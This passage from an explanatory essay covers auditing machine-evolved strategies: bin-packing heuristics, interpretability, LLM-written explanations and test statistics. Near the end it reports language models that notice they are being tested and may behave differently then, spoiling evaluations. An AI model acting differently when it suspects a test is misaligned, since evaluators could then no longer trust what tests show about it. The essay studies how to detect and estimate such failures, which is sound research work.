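The other main rule, c14, is for bins of 100 units and item sizes that follow a Weibull distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Here the average size is about 40, and roughly 8 percent of items are smaller than 20. For an item of size $s$, a bin with $b$ units free and a capacity of $c$, the code first calculates

$$f(s,b) = \frac{(b-c)^2}{s} + \frac{b^2}{s^2} + \frac{b^2}{s^3}$$

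It then makes this score negative for every bin except one that the item would fill exactly. A reader can still follow the rule at this point. In practice $f$ nearly always falls as free space increases, so an exact fit would win, or an empty bin if there were no exact fit.

The last step subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Nothing about packing suggests why the neighbouring bin should matter, and Herrmann and Pallez found that they could get no further by reading the code. The effect is easy to demonstrate. For an item of 50, bins with 60, 80 and 100 units free have $f$ values of 33.5, 10.6 and 4.1. No bin is an exact fit, so all three become negative. The final scores then depend on the order of the bins:

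| Free space, in list order | Final scores, in the same order | c14's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 80, 100 | −33.5, 22.9, 6.5 | The bin with 80 free |
| 80, 60, 100 | −10.6, −22.9, 29.4 | The empty bin |

The item and the bins are the same in both rows, and c14 opens a new bin in only one of them.

Herrmann and Pallez therefore ran c14 alongside WorstFit on 50,000 items and compared the two rules' choices item by item. When both rules chose a bin that was already in use, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit didn't, typically when WorstFit's choice would have left a gap of less than about 20. So c14 roughly uses an exact fit if there is one, follows WorstFit if the gap would be more than about 21, and otherwise opens a new bin, although the number 21 doesn't appear in the code.

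Even this summary is approximate. Following it in the second row of the table would put the item into the bin with 80 units free, leaving a gap of 30. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that c14's behaviour differs from their summary by more than a negligible amount. They needed several rounds of experiments to arrive at the summary, and they say a complete black box would have required the same work, so an auditor who could only feed items to c14 and watch where they went could have done it too.

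### Replacing both rules with two numbers

Both rules seem to work by avoiding gaps that are too large to ignore but too small for later items to fill. Herrmann and Pallez turned this into a rule with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$ (which here is a threshold, not a bin's free space):

1. If the item would leave a gap of at most $a$ in some bin, use the bin with the smallest gap.
2. Otherwise, use a bin where the gap would be more than $b$, choosing among such bins by FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
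3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

On the Weibull case, this heuristic with $a=1$, $b=21$ and WorstFit in the second step used on average 0.12 percent fewer bins than c14 and 3.39 percent fewer than BestFit. On the case c12 was meant for, a version with FirstFit did 0.71 percent better than c12. Tuning $a$ and $b$ took minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch needs millions of queries to a language model.

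A gain of 0.12 percent is practically a tie. The greater benefit is that people know what the two numbers are for. When Herrmann and Pallez tried other distributions of item sizes, the evolved rules did badly, as Sim, Renau and Hart had already found in a larger benchmarking study. On one distribution, c14 did so poorly that its results didn't fit on the graph. The two-number rule would also do badly with its old settings, but a person can choose new ones. When Herrmann and Pallez did this for each distribution, the best version of their rule beat every evolved rule they tested. This comparison somewhat favors their rule, since nobody evolved a new c14 for each distribution.

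People can also work out in advance where the simple rule will fail. If every item is tiny, the rule stops filling each bin when about $b$ units are left, so with capacity $c$ it uses about $c/(c-b)$ times as many bins as necessary. With $c=100$ and $b=21$, that is about 27 percent too many. Finding such a case by reading c14 would be much harder.

### Readable versus understood

The FunSearch paper claims only that its programs "tend to be" interpretable, and this holds up reasonably well for c12. The paper also notes that several of the evolved rules use nearly full bins only when the fit is very tight, which is the first step of the two-number rule. Part of its argument is that a program reveals more than a bare solution does.

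Herrmann and Pallez hold the programs to a stricter standard from a 2016 paper by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, under which a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. They ask whether someone who looked at the code could have predicted that the rule would beat BestFit, and for c14 they say no. Anyone with a calculator can predict c14's next choice, but only by running the program by hand. Predicting what happens when something changes is harder and more useful, and is close to the what-if test that Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen applied to Robby.

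The criticism should not be taken too far. Herrmann and Pallez admit that knowing something better than BestFit existed may have helped them. They also found their rule by studying the evolved rules, which is how FunSearch's creators suggested researchers should use its programs. They found no later work that built on the programs, although 744 papers had cited FunSearch by October 2025, and they count this against the programs' interpretability. This is weak evidence, since they also suspect that nobody had studied these particular distributions before because nobody thought them important.

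An auditor can also test their own reading of a strategy. If the bank's auditor thinks they understand its lending program, they should be able to write a simpler version, predict where the two will disagree, and run both to check. c14 would have quickly exposed a mistaken reading.

### Evolving rules that people can read

Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022), in *EVOTER*, describe a system that restricts its search to lists of if-then rules. Each condition compares an input with a fixed number or with another input, and it can use earlier values of an input too. A rule for the bank might be:

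IF income > 2.5 × debt AND years in job > 3 THEN approve.

A default decision at the end of the list covers every case that no rule matches. The system rejects mutations that would make a rule contradict itself, for example by requiring an applicant to be both over 65 and under 50. It also counts how often each rule applies, so it can exclude inactive rules from breeding. The auditor should ask for these counts, because the evaluator has not tested any rule whose count is zero.

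This format makes some problems much easier to spot. Shahrzad and colleagues illustrate mutation with sample rules, one of which applies only to Asian smokers over 65, and any auditor who found such a condition would ask why it was there. A condition on an applicant's old address would be just as visible, but the auditor would have to know the area to realise what the address was a proxy for.

Reading the rules one at a time can still mislead. In some uses of EVOTER, only the first matching rule takes effect, so the third rule means "approve if these conditions hold and neither of the first two rules applied". This is easy to follow with five rules, but with 200 it is hard to tell what a rule near the end of the list does.

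Shahrzad and colleagues say that it is difficult to quantify how well people can interpret a model, so they measure simplicity instead. One of their measures is the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters and $L$ is the highest probability the model can give to the data. Lower is better, so a model has to justify each extra parameter by fitting the data better. They call such measures proxies for interpretability, and the packing rules show how a proxy like this can go wrong. c12 contains 21 constants, counting thresholds and scores. c14's formula has none apart from a few small exponents, so a count of parameters would make c14 the simpler rule, although it was much harder to understand.

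### Choosing the simplest program that works

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) looked for simple programs that predict a player's next move in rock-paper-scissors. The players were 411 people and four language models, who played 300-round games against simple bots. AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, evolved the programs and scored them on how well they predicted the moves and on their Halstead effort, which estimates how long a program takes to understand from the number and variety of symbols in its code.

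From the programs that offered the best trade-offs between the two, the researchers then picked

$$\arg\max_{\phi}\; s(\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(\phi) > \ell_{\max} - 0.005$$

where $s$ is simplicity, $\ell$ is the prediction score and $\ell_{\max}$ is the best score of any program. In other words, they took the simplest program that was almost as good as the best.

For every kind of player, many programs predicted moves about equally well but differed in complexity, so choosing a simple one reduced accuracy very little. The program for human players tracks how often the opponent has played each move. The one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also takes the previous move into account, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why Gemini won more often. They present the programs as hypotheses about the players and leave to future work whether anything inside Gemini corresponds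 to them. Their caution makes sense, because when several programs fit a player's moves about equally well, those moves alone can't show which one describes the player.

If the bank's simple program decides the loans, an auditor who reads it is reading the actual strategy. But if a neural network decides the loans and the bank has fitted the program to the network's decisions, the program is a hypothesis about the network. The program and the network might agree on nearly all applicants and differ mainly on a small group that the auditor cares about.

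Simple algorithms seem to lose little performance in some engineering problems too. In *MadEvolve*, Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) used language models to evolve algorithms for cosmology. One task was to recover parts of a radio map of the universe that other signals had obscured. The starting algorithm's output had a correlation of 0.743 with the true map. An evolved algorithm with nine tunable parameters raised this to 0.97, and later versions with 30 to 60 parameters improved on it by less than 0.4 percent. The language models tended to keep adding parameters unless the prompt set a limit. But Li and colleagues describe their evolved algorithms as "a patchwork of ideas", so having few parameters doesn't guarantee a clear design.

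### Explanations written by a language model

If a program remains hard to follow, a language model can explain it fluently in seconds, but the auditor then has to check whether the explanation is true.

Herrmann and Pallez also reprint a packing rule from a system called EoH, in which a language model writes both the code and descriptions of the ideas behind it. One line adds 0.5 to a bin's score if its free space is more than four times the size of the item. The comment on this line describes it as a term "to penalize large bins". All the bins have the same capacity, so "large" presumably means having a lot of free space. But the item goes to the bin with the highest score, so the line favours such bins instead of penalizing them.

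Xu, Liu and Ong (2025), in *EvoSpeak*, evolved rules for scheduling jobs in a simulated factory and asked ChatGPT to explain rules of this kind. In the paper's example, one rule combines transport time, processing times, the number of operations remaining and two measures of the queue. ChatGPT said this rule "optimizes routing using slack and transport times". Slack is the spare time a job has before it is due, but the rule contains no slack term and no due date. Another rule in the example twice multiplies something by the queue length minus itself, which is always zero. It would have been useful for ChatGPT to say that readers can ignore those parts, but it didn't mention them.

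A single example can't show how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes. Xu and colleagues intended to assess how faithful the explanations were to the rules, but their results include no measure of this. They did test using ChatGPT to write starting rules for the search. This led to significantly better schedules in three of six single-goal tests and made no significant difference in the rest. The starting rules also tended to be longer than randomly generated ones, which wouldn't have made the results easier to read.

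MadEvolve's reports give the auditor more to check. The system traces the best program's ancestors and lists how much each edit changed the score. Then a language model, given background on the relevant physics, compares the final program with the original and suggests why the changes helped. The list of ancestors comes from the log, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the model's judgement for it. Thompson and Layzell learned a lot about their circuit from the same kind of evidence.

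Li and colleagues found that the reports substantially sped up their own understanding, although they mention shortcomings, which they attribute to the models' limited reasoning. In one task, the main improvement was to predict a signal from hot gas by multiplying a density term by a temperature term, which they, as physicists, could recognise as physically reasonable. The bank's auditor has no comparable theory of who repays a loan, and may find it harder to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one.

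### When people feel that they understand

In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight engineers and researchers to learn what people want when they try to follow this kind of search. Each participant explored a run of 50 evolved programs in an existing interface, and one complained that "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". Participants found short descriptions of the idea behind each program more helpful than code and scores. One of the paper's co-authors, an experienced user of the interface, regularly pasted code into ChatGPT and asked what the idea was.

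The team then built EvoMaestro, which adds a map of all the programs, written summaries and a chat assistant that annotates the code. Twelve people tried both interfaces and rated, from 1 to 7, how well each helped them understand the search. EvoMaestro averaged 6.20 and the older interface averaged 4.65. The chat assistant was the highest-rated feature.

These ratings measure how well people felt they understood. Participants had to describe the programs' strategies, but the published results don't score whether their descriptions were right. A fluent but wrong explanation might well have earned a high rating. Liang and colleagues warn that the generated explanations may be "plausible yet incorrect", and that experts may miss errors, especially outside their own field. With EvoMaestro, participants found the work less frustrating but didn't rate their own success at the tasks significantly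 higher.

A seven-day demonstration provides better evidence of understanding, although its only user was the co-author who used to paste code into ChatGPT. He was evolving programs to route traffic in a computing cluster, and each program had 50 seconds to run. A summary of the search made him wonder whether the best programs were using all of that time. Before asking the chat assistant to explain the code, he checked their test results and found that none had run for more than 20 seconds. So he told the system to make the best program keep searching until just before the limit, and its score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500.

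## Spot-test the strategy

An auditor who can't understand a strategy by reading it can still run it. Suppose the bank's auditor draws 300 applications at random from last year's files. A panel of experienced loan officers works out the right decision for each one, and the program agrees with the panel every time. The auditor can then do a short calculation to find out how much to conclude from this.

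### What a clean sample shows

Let $p$ be the share of all applications that the program decides wrongly. It passes one randomly drawn test with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a clean run would be surprising. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

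The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A program with a failure rate above $3/n$ would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all $n$ tests, so statisticians call $3/n$ the 95 percent upper bound.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a program failing once in 10,000 decisions passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.9% |
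| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

If 300 tests produce no failures, they are enough to support the claim that the failure rate is under 1 percent. But they are nearly useless for finding a fault that shows up once in 10,000 decisions, and a program with that fault will make about 100 mistakes in a million decisions. To support the same claim, the auditor needs 473 tests if one fails and 628 if two fail.

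Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to calculate the chance that the system will keep working. They consider an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then watches the system run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

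After 1,000 clean hours, the observer should give even odds on another 1,000. If the bank's auditor reasons the same way about decisions, then after 300 clean tests the auditor should give the program only an even chance of getting through its next 300 applications without a mistake. The auditor can be 95 percent confident that roughly the next 15 will be free of mistakes.

This assumes that the auditor drew the cases at random from the ones that matter, and that the panel notices every mistake. The second assumption is doubtful for loans, because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If the panel misses half of the program's mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate doubles, to 2 percent for 300 clean tests.

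### When 1 percent is far too many

Littlewood and Strigini discuss a common requirement for civil aircraft, fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They calculate that a critical system that only just meets it still has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating the required rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

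Also in 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, worked through a similar target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour flight, which means the average time to the first failure would be about $10^{10}$ hours. One copy of the system would take 1.14 million years to run that long, and 10,000 copies running side by side would still take 114 years. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

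They do identify an exception. The expected testing time is roughly

$$D \approx \frac{R\,K\,t}{P}$$

where $R$ is the time one test takes, $K$ is how many inputs the system handles per unit of time, $t$ is the length of the mission and $P$ is the acceptable probability of failure. A flight control system handles about ten inputs a second. If a system handled one input a day and each test still took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to 1.32 years. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer per test, and that someone also has to determine whether each answer is right.

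The bank's program could well benefit from this exception in terms of computing time. At a millisecond per decision, a computer could run it on a billion applications in under 12 days. But no panel can judge a billion decisions. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe the same shift in engineering in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so confidence increasingly depended on whether people could trust the test equipment and the procedure for judging the answers.

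Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't close the gap either. In test records that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them brings less improvement. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long period of running without failures.

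The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars kill people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

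*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't depend on that approximation, and the approximation should be accurate enough with 96 deaths. More importantly, the RAND report concerns cars before their release. A commercial fleet of 2,500 cars, driving at the same pace, would cover 275 million miles in six months, but by then the public would already have been exposed to any faults in the cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Phil Koopman called the RAND report dated and said that people had since done much to explore why such a calculation may not establish that the cars are acceptably safe.

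Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only 1,000. This observer essentially has to believe the system will run that long before testing begins. They examined other evidence that might justify such a belief, including a developer's good record, proofs, and backup versions written by separate teams, and concluded that even combined it falls short, often by several orders of magnitude. They still thought so in 2011. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because how much anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can pay for.

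### Where complexity matters

The $3/n$ rule doesn't depend on the kind of program being tested, so 300 clean tests give the same bound on the failure rate for a three-line rule as for a network with ten million weights. The network is still harder to vouch for, because an auditor usually wants to know more than an average failure rate. They want to predict from the tested cases what the program will do in particular untested cases, and whether they can do this depends heavily on the program's form.

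Suppose a program approves or rejects applicants by income alone, and there are 1,000 possible income levels. If the auditor knows that the program approves everyone at or above some cut-off, they can start by testing level 500. If the program approves, the cut-off is at or below 500; otherwise it is above 500. Each further test roughly halves the remaining range, and since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, ten well-chosen tests are enough to determine the decisions for all 1,000 levels. But if the program could follow any rule, such as one that approves level 412 and rejects 411 and 413, ten tests reveal only ten decisions and leave 990 unknown. Even after 990 tests, the auditor could not deduce any of the last ten decisions.

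Random sampling works equally well on both programs. If the auditor tests 300 of the 1,000 levels at random and finds no mistakes, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the program gets at most eight levels wrong, though for the arbitrary rule they can't say which levels any wrong ones would be.

The two cases differ in capacity, the number of different input-output patterns a class of strategies can express. For 1,000 levels, there are 1,001 cut-off rules (counting the one that rejects everybody) and $2^{1000}$ arbitrary rules. The ten questions are enough only because the auditor knows in advance that the rule is a cut-off. People regularly make similar inferences from a few tests, often without noticing what they have assumed.

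Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved a general result of this kind. It concerns demographic parity, measured here as one group's approval rate minus the other's, so that it runs from −1 to 1. They make these assumptions:

- There is a finite set of possible applicants, and the auditor knows which group each one belongs to.
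- The program answers yes or no, and its answers to the auditor are genuine.
- The auditor knows what class of models the program comes from.
- After the audit, the owner may switch to any other model in that class that gives the same answers to the questions the auditor asked.

The auditor wants a guarantee that the parity gap can't change much after such a switch. So Godinot and colleagues look at all the models that fit the answers received, and measure the distance between the largest and the smallest gap among them. If the class can fit any pattern of answers whatsoever, this distance is

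$$2 - \bigl(\text{share of group 1 tested} + \text{share of group 0 tested}\bigr)$$

The proof uses two models that fit all the answers the auditor has received. One approves every untested member of group 1 and rejects every untested member of group 0, and the other does the reverse. The formula therefore depends only on how many people the auditor tested from each group, not on which people they were or what the program decided about them. An auditor who chooses each question based on earlier answers can do no better than one who picks the same number of people from each group at random.

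Suppose an auditor tests a tenth of each group in a pool of 1,000 possible applicants, with 300 in one group and 700 in the other. The distance is $2 - 0.2 = 1.8$ out of a possible 2, so the answers guarantee almost nothing about later models. But the same 100 answers give a usable estimate of the gap in the program that produced them, typically accurate to within about 0.2. Both results hold because the estimate relies on the program staying the same. If the program existed before the auditor drew the sample, the sample would miss what is unusual about it only through very bad luck. A model that arrives after the sample may differ from its predecessor on exactly the applicants the auditor didn't test. The bank's monthly updates could produce such a model unintentionally.

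Few real models can fit anything, so Godinot and colleagues also studied a toy program that memorises the answers for some applicants and rejects all the others. With 1,000 applicants and room to memorise 500, even the best choice of 300 questions left a distance of about 1. They then tried linear models, simple neural networks and two kinds of decision-tree model on three real datasets, using a tenth of each dataset as the audit sample. To measure capacity, they gave the cases random labels and checked how well the best model of each kind could match them. Models that matched random labels better also left the auditor with a wider range of possible gaps. On two of the datasets, the range for the highest-capacity tree models was close to the maximum of 2. On the third, which concerns criminal defendants, no model had much capacity by this measure and the effect was weaker.

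Godinot and colleagues conclude that large models now in use can't be audited more efficiently than by random sampling. This goes further than the theorem, which applies only to model classes that can fit any data, and their experiments used models much smaller than a language model. The theorem also describes the worst case. A network that could approve level 412 and reject its neighbours won't necessarily do so after training on real loans, but an auditor who relies on this is assuming something about training that the test answers don't establish.

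The auditor's knowledge matters as much as the program's form. If the auditor doesn't know what class of models the bank uses, they can't rule out any pattern of answers, so the theorem applies even if the program is a simple cut-off. Every test becomes more informative if the bank builds in a constraint, such as never counting a higher income against an applicant, and lets the auditor verify it.

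### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Some developers of language models want to predict failures too rare to appear in their tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at the AI company Anthropic, point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Their method relies on a language model choosing its words partly at random. A model that refuses a dangerous request might still comply on one attempt in a million, and its developer can often calculate that probability directly.

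The method has four steps:

1. For each test query, measure the probability $p$ that the model produces the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the point where $S = 1/n$, which gives the probability to expect from the worst of $n$ queries.

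Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the line is straight, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.002, and the worst in a million about 0.065. A developer could therefore predict misbehavior even if the model had never misbehaved in testing.

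Jones and colleagues tested this with queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Ordinary queries mostly determine the shape of the bell curve, and they may be a poor guide to extreme ones.

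They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer among all $n$ queries,

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

which can be high even if no single query is dangerous. A million queries with a probability of one in a million each give a 63 percent chance of at least one bad answer. With 1,000 test queries, the average error of these forecasts was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts depend on test queries and real ones coming from the same source, and on ten queries being enough to reveal how the extremes behave. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to which queries are in the test set. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because it is impractical to establish the true answer for billions of queries. They expect the line to extend to that scale but haven't shown this.

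The bank's program always gives the same answer to the same application, so it has no randomness to exploit. Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center studied this kind of case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They made small language models always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), and asked how often a random input would make a model choose one particular token. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to establish the true probabilities, which lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

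Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes a rare output, such as a failure, more common, then corrects for the change. If only one natural input in a million has some odd feature, the method might give that feature to one input in ten and count each failure among those inputs as 1/100,000 of a failure. This is close to searching for failures, and if the search finds none, the estimate is zero.

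The second approach records the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't need to find a failure. It splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method then counts how many of these would produce the rare output. It assumes the two parts vary independently, which may be false.

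Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because some failures are practically impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that leads to a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

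How to score such estimates is a problem in itself. With true probability $p$ and estimate $q$, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For an estimate of zero it is infinite, so they adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an auditor in the field won't have the true probabilities, as those are what the auditor is trying to find. They propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

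They also propose an estimator that reaches a rare event in stages. From a population of internal states, it keeps those closest to producing the rare output, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. If a tenth survive each stage, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, this method beat the recombination method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. An auditor of a system that could kill people might reasonably prefer the recombination method, even though it is more biased.

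All these estimators are still far from meeting the bank's needs. The models had at most four layers, and the "failure" was a single token. The new method also depends on a fitted approximation of the network's normal internal activity, and any error in that approximation carries over into its estimates.

### Whether the tests resemble use

Testing a program on a random sample of last year's applications measures its failure rate only for applications like those. Suppose the program wrongly rejects everyone paid by several employers at once, a group that made up 0.1 percent of last year's applicants. The program has a 74 percent chance of passing 300 random tests. If the bank then advertises to delivery workers and this group grows to 5 percent of applicants, the failure rate rises to 5 percent, five times the bound the auditor reported, even though the program hasn't changed.

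Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment. The same operating system can be reliable at one site but not at another, and they knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, which they would need to predict reliability in one environment from results in another. Testing Robby on bare grids, however many times, would not have shown how a few inner walls would affect his score. The auditor can at least compare new applications with the ones in the sample, and stop relying on the old bound when they start to differ.

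Language models are harder to spot-test because they may act differently when they suspect a test. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported models that write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Evaluators can't tell from these remarks how often models suspect a test, because a model may do so without writing it down. The remarks also don't prove that the model would have acted differently without that suspicion. To find that out, an evaluator has to give the model more and less realistic versions of the same task and compare what it does.

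As with Ofria's self-copying programs, this can spoil a test without any intention to deceive. If a strategy responds to any feature that test cases have and real cases lack, a sample with no failures bounds the failure rate only for cases with that feature. Testing on recorded real cases removes some of these differences, but this is harder when the system acts in the world and the evaluator has to simulate the results.

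Wu and Hilton suggest a more ambitious approach to models that might behave well only when they detect a test. An auditor would define a distribution that gives at least a small probability to every input the model could really receive, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output over that distribution. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model could not meet it by accident. The auditor would also need estimators that can measure tiny probabilities over whole conversations and plans, because Wu and Hilton's estimators handle one token at a time.

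## Choose the test cases

Most people who test a program pick some cases that seem revealing, rather than relying only on random samples. The bank's auditor might start with a hard application, from a self-employed person with an irregular income, two old debts and a recent inheritance. If the program's decision matches the loan officers', the auditor may feel free to skip easy applications, such as one from a nurse with savings and no debts.

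Testing only the hard cases would be sensible for a new loan officer. Most people learn arithmetic before calculus, so an examiner who sees a correct calculus answer can usually skip the addition. But a search for high-scoring programs doesn't have to produce abilities in that order. If last year's data included many self-employed applicants and hardly any nurses with savings, the program may be better at judging the self-employed applicants, even though people find them harder.

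### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make such inferences about language models. They define the human generalization function as

$$b(x \mid x', f)$$

After seeing model $f$ answer question $x'$, a person has a belief $b(x\mid x',f)$, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer another question $x$ correctly. If the person's belief beforehand was $b(x\mid f)$, seeing the answer changed it by $b(x\mid x',f)-b(x\mid f)$.

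The 16,347 questions used to collect these beliefs came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, which cover subjects from law to chemistry as well as logic puzzles. Each participant was given 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, they estimated how likely a language model was to get one question right, saw how a model had answered the other, and then gave a new estimate.

For most random pairs, the answer to one question didn't change people's beliefs about the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore collected the data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and the next stage used mostly those pairs. The final dataset has 18,972 examples, 492 of which each combine the judgements of at least eight people.

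People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT identified which was which about 81 percent of the time. A simple formula based only on whether the first answer was right did so 60 percent of the time. Wrong answers had a predicted 46 percent chance of changing a belief, compared with 32 percent for right ones. One participant explained a change of mind by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

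In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues mixed answers from language models with answers from people, without telling participants the source of each. The questions covered school chemistry and simple logic. Participants' confidence predicted performance on the next question better for people than for models. This is direct evidence that judging from earlier answers works better for people than for language models, though only 15 people supplied the human answers.

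### When a better model does worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a spot test can mislead. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may conclude that it can do all of mathematics.

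Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The user gives the second model all 300 questions, and it gets 100 wrong. The second model has given 100 more right answers than the first and 100 more wrong ones, so the user is worse off with it only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

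To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them by

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $b$ is the person's belief that the answer will be correct, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to wrong answers. They then rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. Each $\alpha$ corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. At a threshold of 50 percent, GPT-4 came first with 0.569 and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came last with 0.466. At 99 percent, the order reversed, with Alpaca first at 0.392 and GPT-4 last at 0.379.

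They conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The beliefs in this part of the study are BERT's predictions of what people would think, and nobody chose which questions to give the models. The difference of 0.013 comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. On an alternative measure, GPT-4 did best at a threshold of 95 percent and came last only at 99 percent.

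At 99 percent, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, and the rescaling mostly cancels out how many of those a model gives, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. By this estimate, people would have been about 62 percent confident of a correct answer on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, and 61 percent on those Alpaca got wrong. GPT-4 could have the worse score and still cause fewer mistakes overall, because it gets fewer questions wrong.

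All eight models date from 2023 or earlier. Later studies have examined parts of the argument instead of repeating the survey with current models, and their findings differ on how much people care which tasks a machine fails. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people expect AI to find the same tasks hard that humans do. People treat an AI's failure on a task humans find easy, or its success on one humans find hard, as highly informative about its overall performance. This can lead them to use it when they shouldn't or avoid it when it would help.

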